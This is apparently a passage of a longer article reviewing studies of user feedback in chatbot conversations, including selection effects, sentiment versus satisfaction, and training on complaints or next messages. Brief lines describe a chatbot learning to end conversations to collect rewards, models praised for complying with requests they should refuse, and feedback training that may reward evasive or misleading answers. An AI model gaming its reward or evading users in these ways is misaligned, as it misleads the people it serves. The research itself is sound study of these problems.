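Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, also found mostly negative feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. In the first 300 conversations, they found 101 pieces of feedback, nine of them positive. When they had a language model search the whole collection, negative feedback was about 15 times as common as positive. They point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical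 use.

Conversational feedback therefore has its own selection effect, which can be very large. In the messages from Google's developers, there was one sign of satisfaction for every seven of dissatisfaction, so someone who took the messages at face value would conclude that only one answer in eight was satisfactory. Suppose that 80% of answers actually satisfied the developers, or four for every one that didn't. Dissatisfied developers would then have been 28 times (4 × 7) as likely as satisfied ones to show their opinion in writing.

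Users don't react to the last answer in a conversation, which may have solved the problem or made them give up. A third of the conversations in Google's study contained only one message from the developer, so the researchers had no reaction to score. A long failed conversation, however, can count several times. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten messages, compared with four for neutral ones.

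A fall in complaints is hard to interpret because dissatisfied users may leave instead of complaining. Suppose 300 answers in 1,000 fail, and 200 of the users who receive them complain while 100 leave. If the model becomes so discouraging that half of those 200 users leave without complaining, complaints fall to 100 even though the same number of answers fail. A model trained to avoid complaints could learn to end conversations, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye when it was rewarded for receiving hearts.

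### Polite failures and satisfied complainers

Tone is also a poor guide to satisfaction. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) studied 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. In one, a customer wrote politely about a failed refund, thanked the agent and then gave the lowest rating. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose software analyses customer conversations, so the company has an interest in the result.

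Potteiger had a language model label the tone of each conversation and, separately, estimate the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. He compared both with the 3,911 ratings that customers had left. The satisfaction estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, compared with 0.36 for tone. Only 29% of the rated conversations labeled negative in tone had three stars or fewer, compared with 51% of those with low estimated satisfaction. But each method found only about 30% of the low ratings, so most unhappy customers who left a rating didn't sound unhappy enough for either method to detect it.

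People also complain about things they like. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) reports that positive comments in two product surveys were a sign of high satisfaction, but many satisfied users also left negative comments, perhaps hoping that the company would fix a problem.

Estimating satisfaction from what customers write can cover those who give no rating. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) estimated satisfaction in 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods company, only 6% of which had a customer rating. The rated conversations averaged 3.62 out of 5, while all conversations averaged 2.91. Customers who gave no rating seem to have been less satisfied than those who did, as on eBay but not at the online retailers that emailed their buyers.

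The size of this gap is uncertain. In the chat channel, the model's estimates correlated at about 0.65 with customers' own ratings, but they were off by at least two points in 83 of 385 cases. Leaving out those 83 raises the correlation to 0.91, though Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that removing the misses afterwards doesn't validate the method. About 80% of the ratings came from chat, while the full set also included phone calls, so some of the gap could reflect the problems people phone about.

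### Do complaints make good training data?

A developer learns far more from a complaint such as "you forgot the import" than from a thumbs-down. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such complaints.

In a 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. One human annotator, who didn't know which model had written which response, preferred the trained models to the untrained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But most of the gain had little to do with the praise. The untrained models had never been trained to chat, so any sensible conversations might have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on random conversations instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the untrained version 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers.

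Liu and colleagues also found that the requests that led to praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising the model for going along with a request it should have refused. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each answer that had drawn one. They gave it only the original request for the first version, and added the old answer and the complaint for the second.

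A reward model then compared the two versions. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the version informed by the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model's input included the complaint, and 19% when it didn't. The lower figure partly reflects missing information. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, a vegan recipe seems oddly restrictive when judged against the first request alone. The 48% is the more serious result, because it suggests that using the complaint didn't improve the response even when the reward model also had the complaint.

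Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. These are the results for answers based on WildChat.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna, Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| New answers to random requests | 6.19, 5.96 | 28.7, 56.2 |
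| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38, 5.77 | 28.0, 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaints | 6.86, 6.32 | 23.4, 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training taught the models to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already complete. They conclude that conversational feedback is informative about users but noisy as a learning signal. It is also hard to detect, since their automatic detector caught only 36% of the feedback they found by labelling every message in 109 conversations by hand.

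### Fixes that AI judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback works and the judges are at fault. They first took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code, and had a model insert four kinds of error, one at a time, such as reversing a condition or deleting a crucial step. The model also wrote a short complaint, like one a user might type, explaining how to fix the error.

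They then collected 1,000 real complaints from public conversations, keeping only those that a filter classified as relevant to anyone asking the same question. The filter rejected about half of the feedback, including personal preferences like the vegan recipe. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised each faulty answer with and without the complaint, and another AI model checked whether each revision addressed the complaint.

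| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the fix when only the informed revision had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

For the small model and planted errors, the paper's text gives slightly different figures of 43% and 78%, but the gain is similar.

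The last column comes from a second test, in which an AI judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It often chose the one that still contained the error. Complaints raised the share of revisions that improved content rather than style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favoured stylistic polish. They also found that a model was worse at judging problems it couldn't fix unaided. Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the problem alone, and 72% when it had needed the complaint.

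The results for planted errors are fairly reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. Explaining how to fix an error helped the models, as expected, but so did vaguer complaints. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the large model's success rate by about three percentage points and the small model's by ten.

The results for real complaints are much weaker. The researchers compared the AI checker's verdicts with human annotation using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. This also casts doubt on the judge's 34% and 54%, because the same checker selected the cases in which only one revision had worked. When the checker was wrong, the revision it counted as a fix may not have been one,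 so the judge may not have missed anything.

The checker also measured whether a revision did what the complaint asked, which favours revisions written in response to the complaint. Even if the user was wrong, a model that made the requested change would get credit for a fix.

The 2026 paper weakens one of Liu and colleagues' arguments. A 48% or 19% win rate can't show that complaints are useless if automated judges regularly miss the corrections that complaints produce. But the paper doesn't overturn their training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised individual answers and trained no models, though they expect their findings to carry over to training. Judge bias could have affected the benchmark scores too, since GPT-4 graded both tests, but that explanation would also have to account for why the same training raised one score and lowered the other. The two teams also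 used different complaints, because Liu and colleagues didn't filter out personal preferences.

### Learning from the next message

Better evidence on training comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method doesn't need to classify a message as praise or complaint. It compares how likely the model was to write each word of its answer before and after seeing the user's next message:

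$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the probability the model assigns, yᵢ is a word in the answer, y_{<i} stands for the words before it, x is the conversation so far and o is the user's next message. Suppose the model would open an email with "Hey" 20% of the time, but only 2% of the time when it is also shown the user's request for something more formal. Then A is log(0.02/0.20), about −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training barely changes the model.

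The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection that selects for signs of feedback and keeps about 3% of the original conversations. For comparison, they also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 random conversations.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
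| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

The gains are modest, and with random conversations one of them becomes a loss. The IFEval result matters more than its size suggests, because a program can check whether an answer follows those instructions, so a judge's preference for polished answers can't explain it. Conversational feedback seems to contain something a model can learn, at least after filtering.

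Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that learning from users' next messages may also reward evasive, misleading or unsafe answers, and their method can't separate good influences from bad ones. They had to leave out about 6,000 conversations that ended after a single answer. Presumably some of those users had what they needed and others had given up, but the method couldn't learn from either group without a next message.
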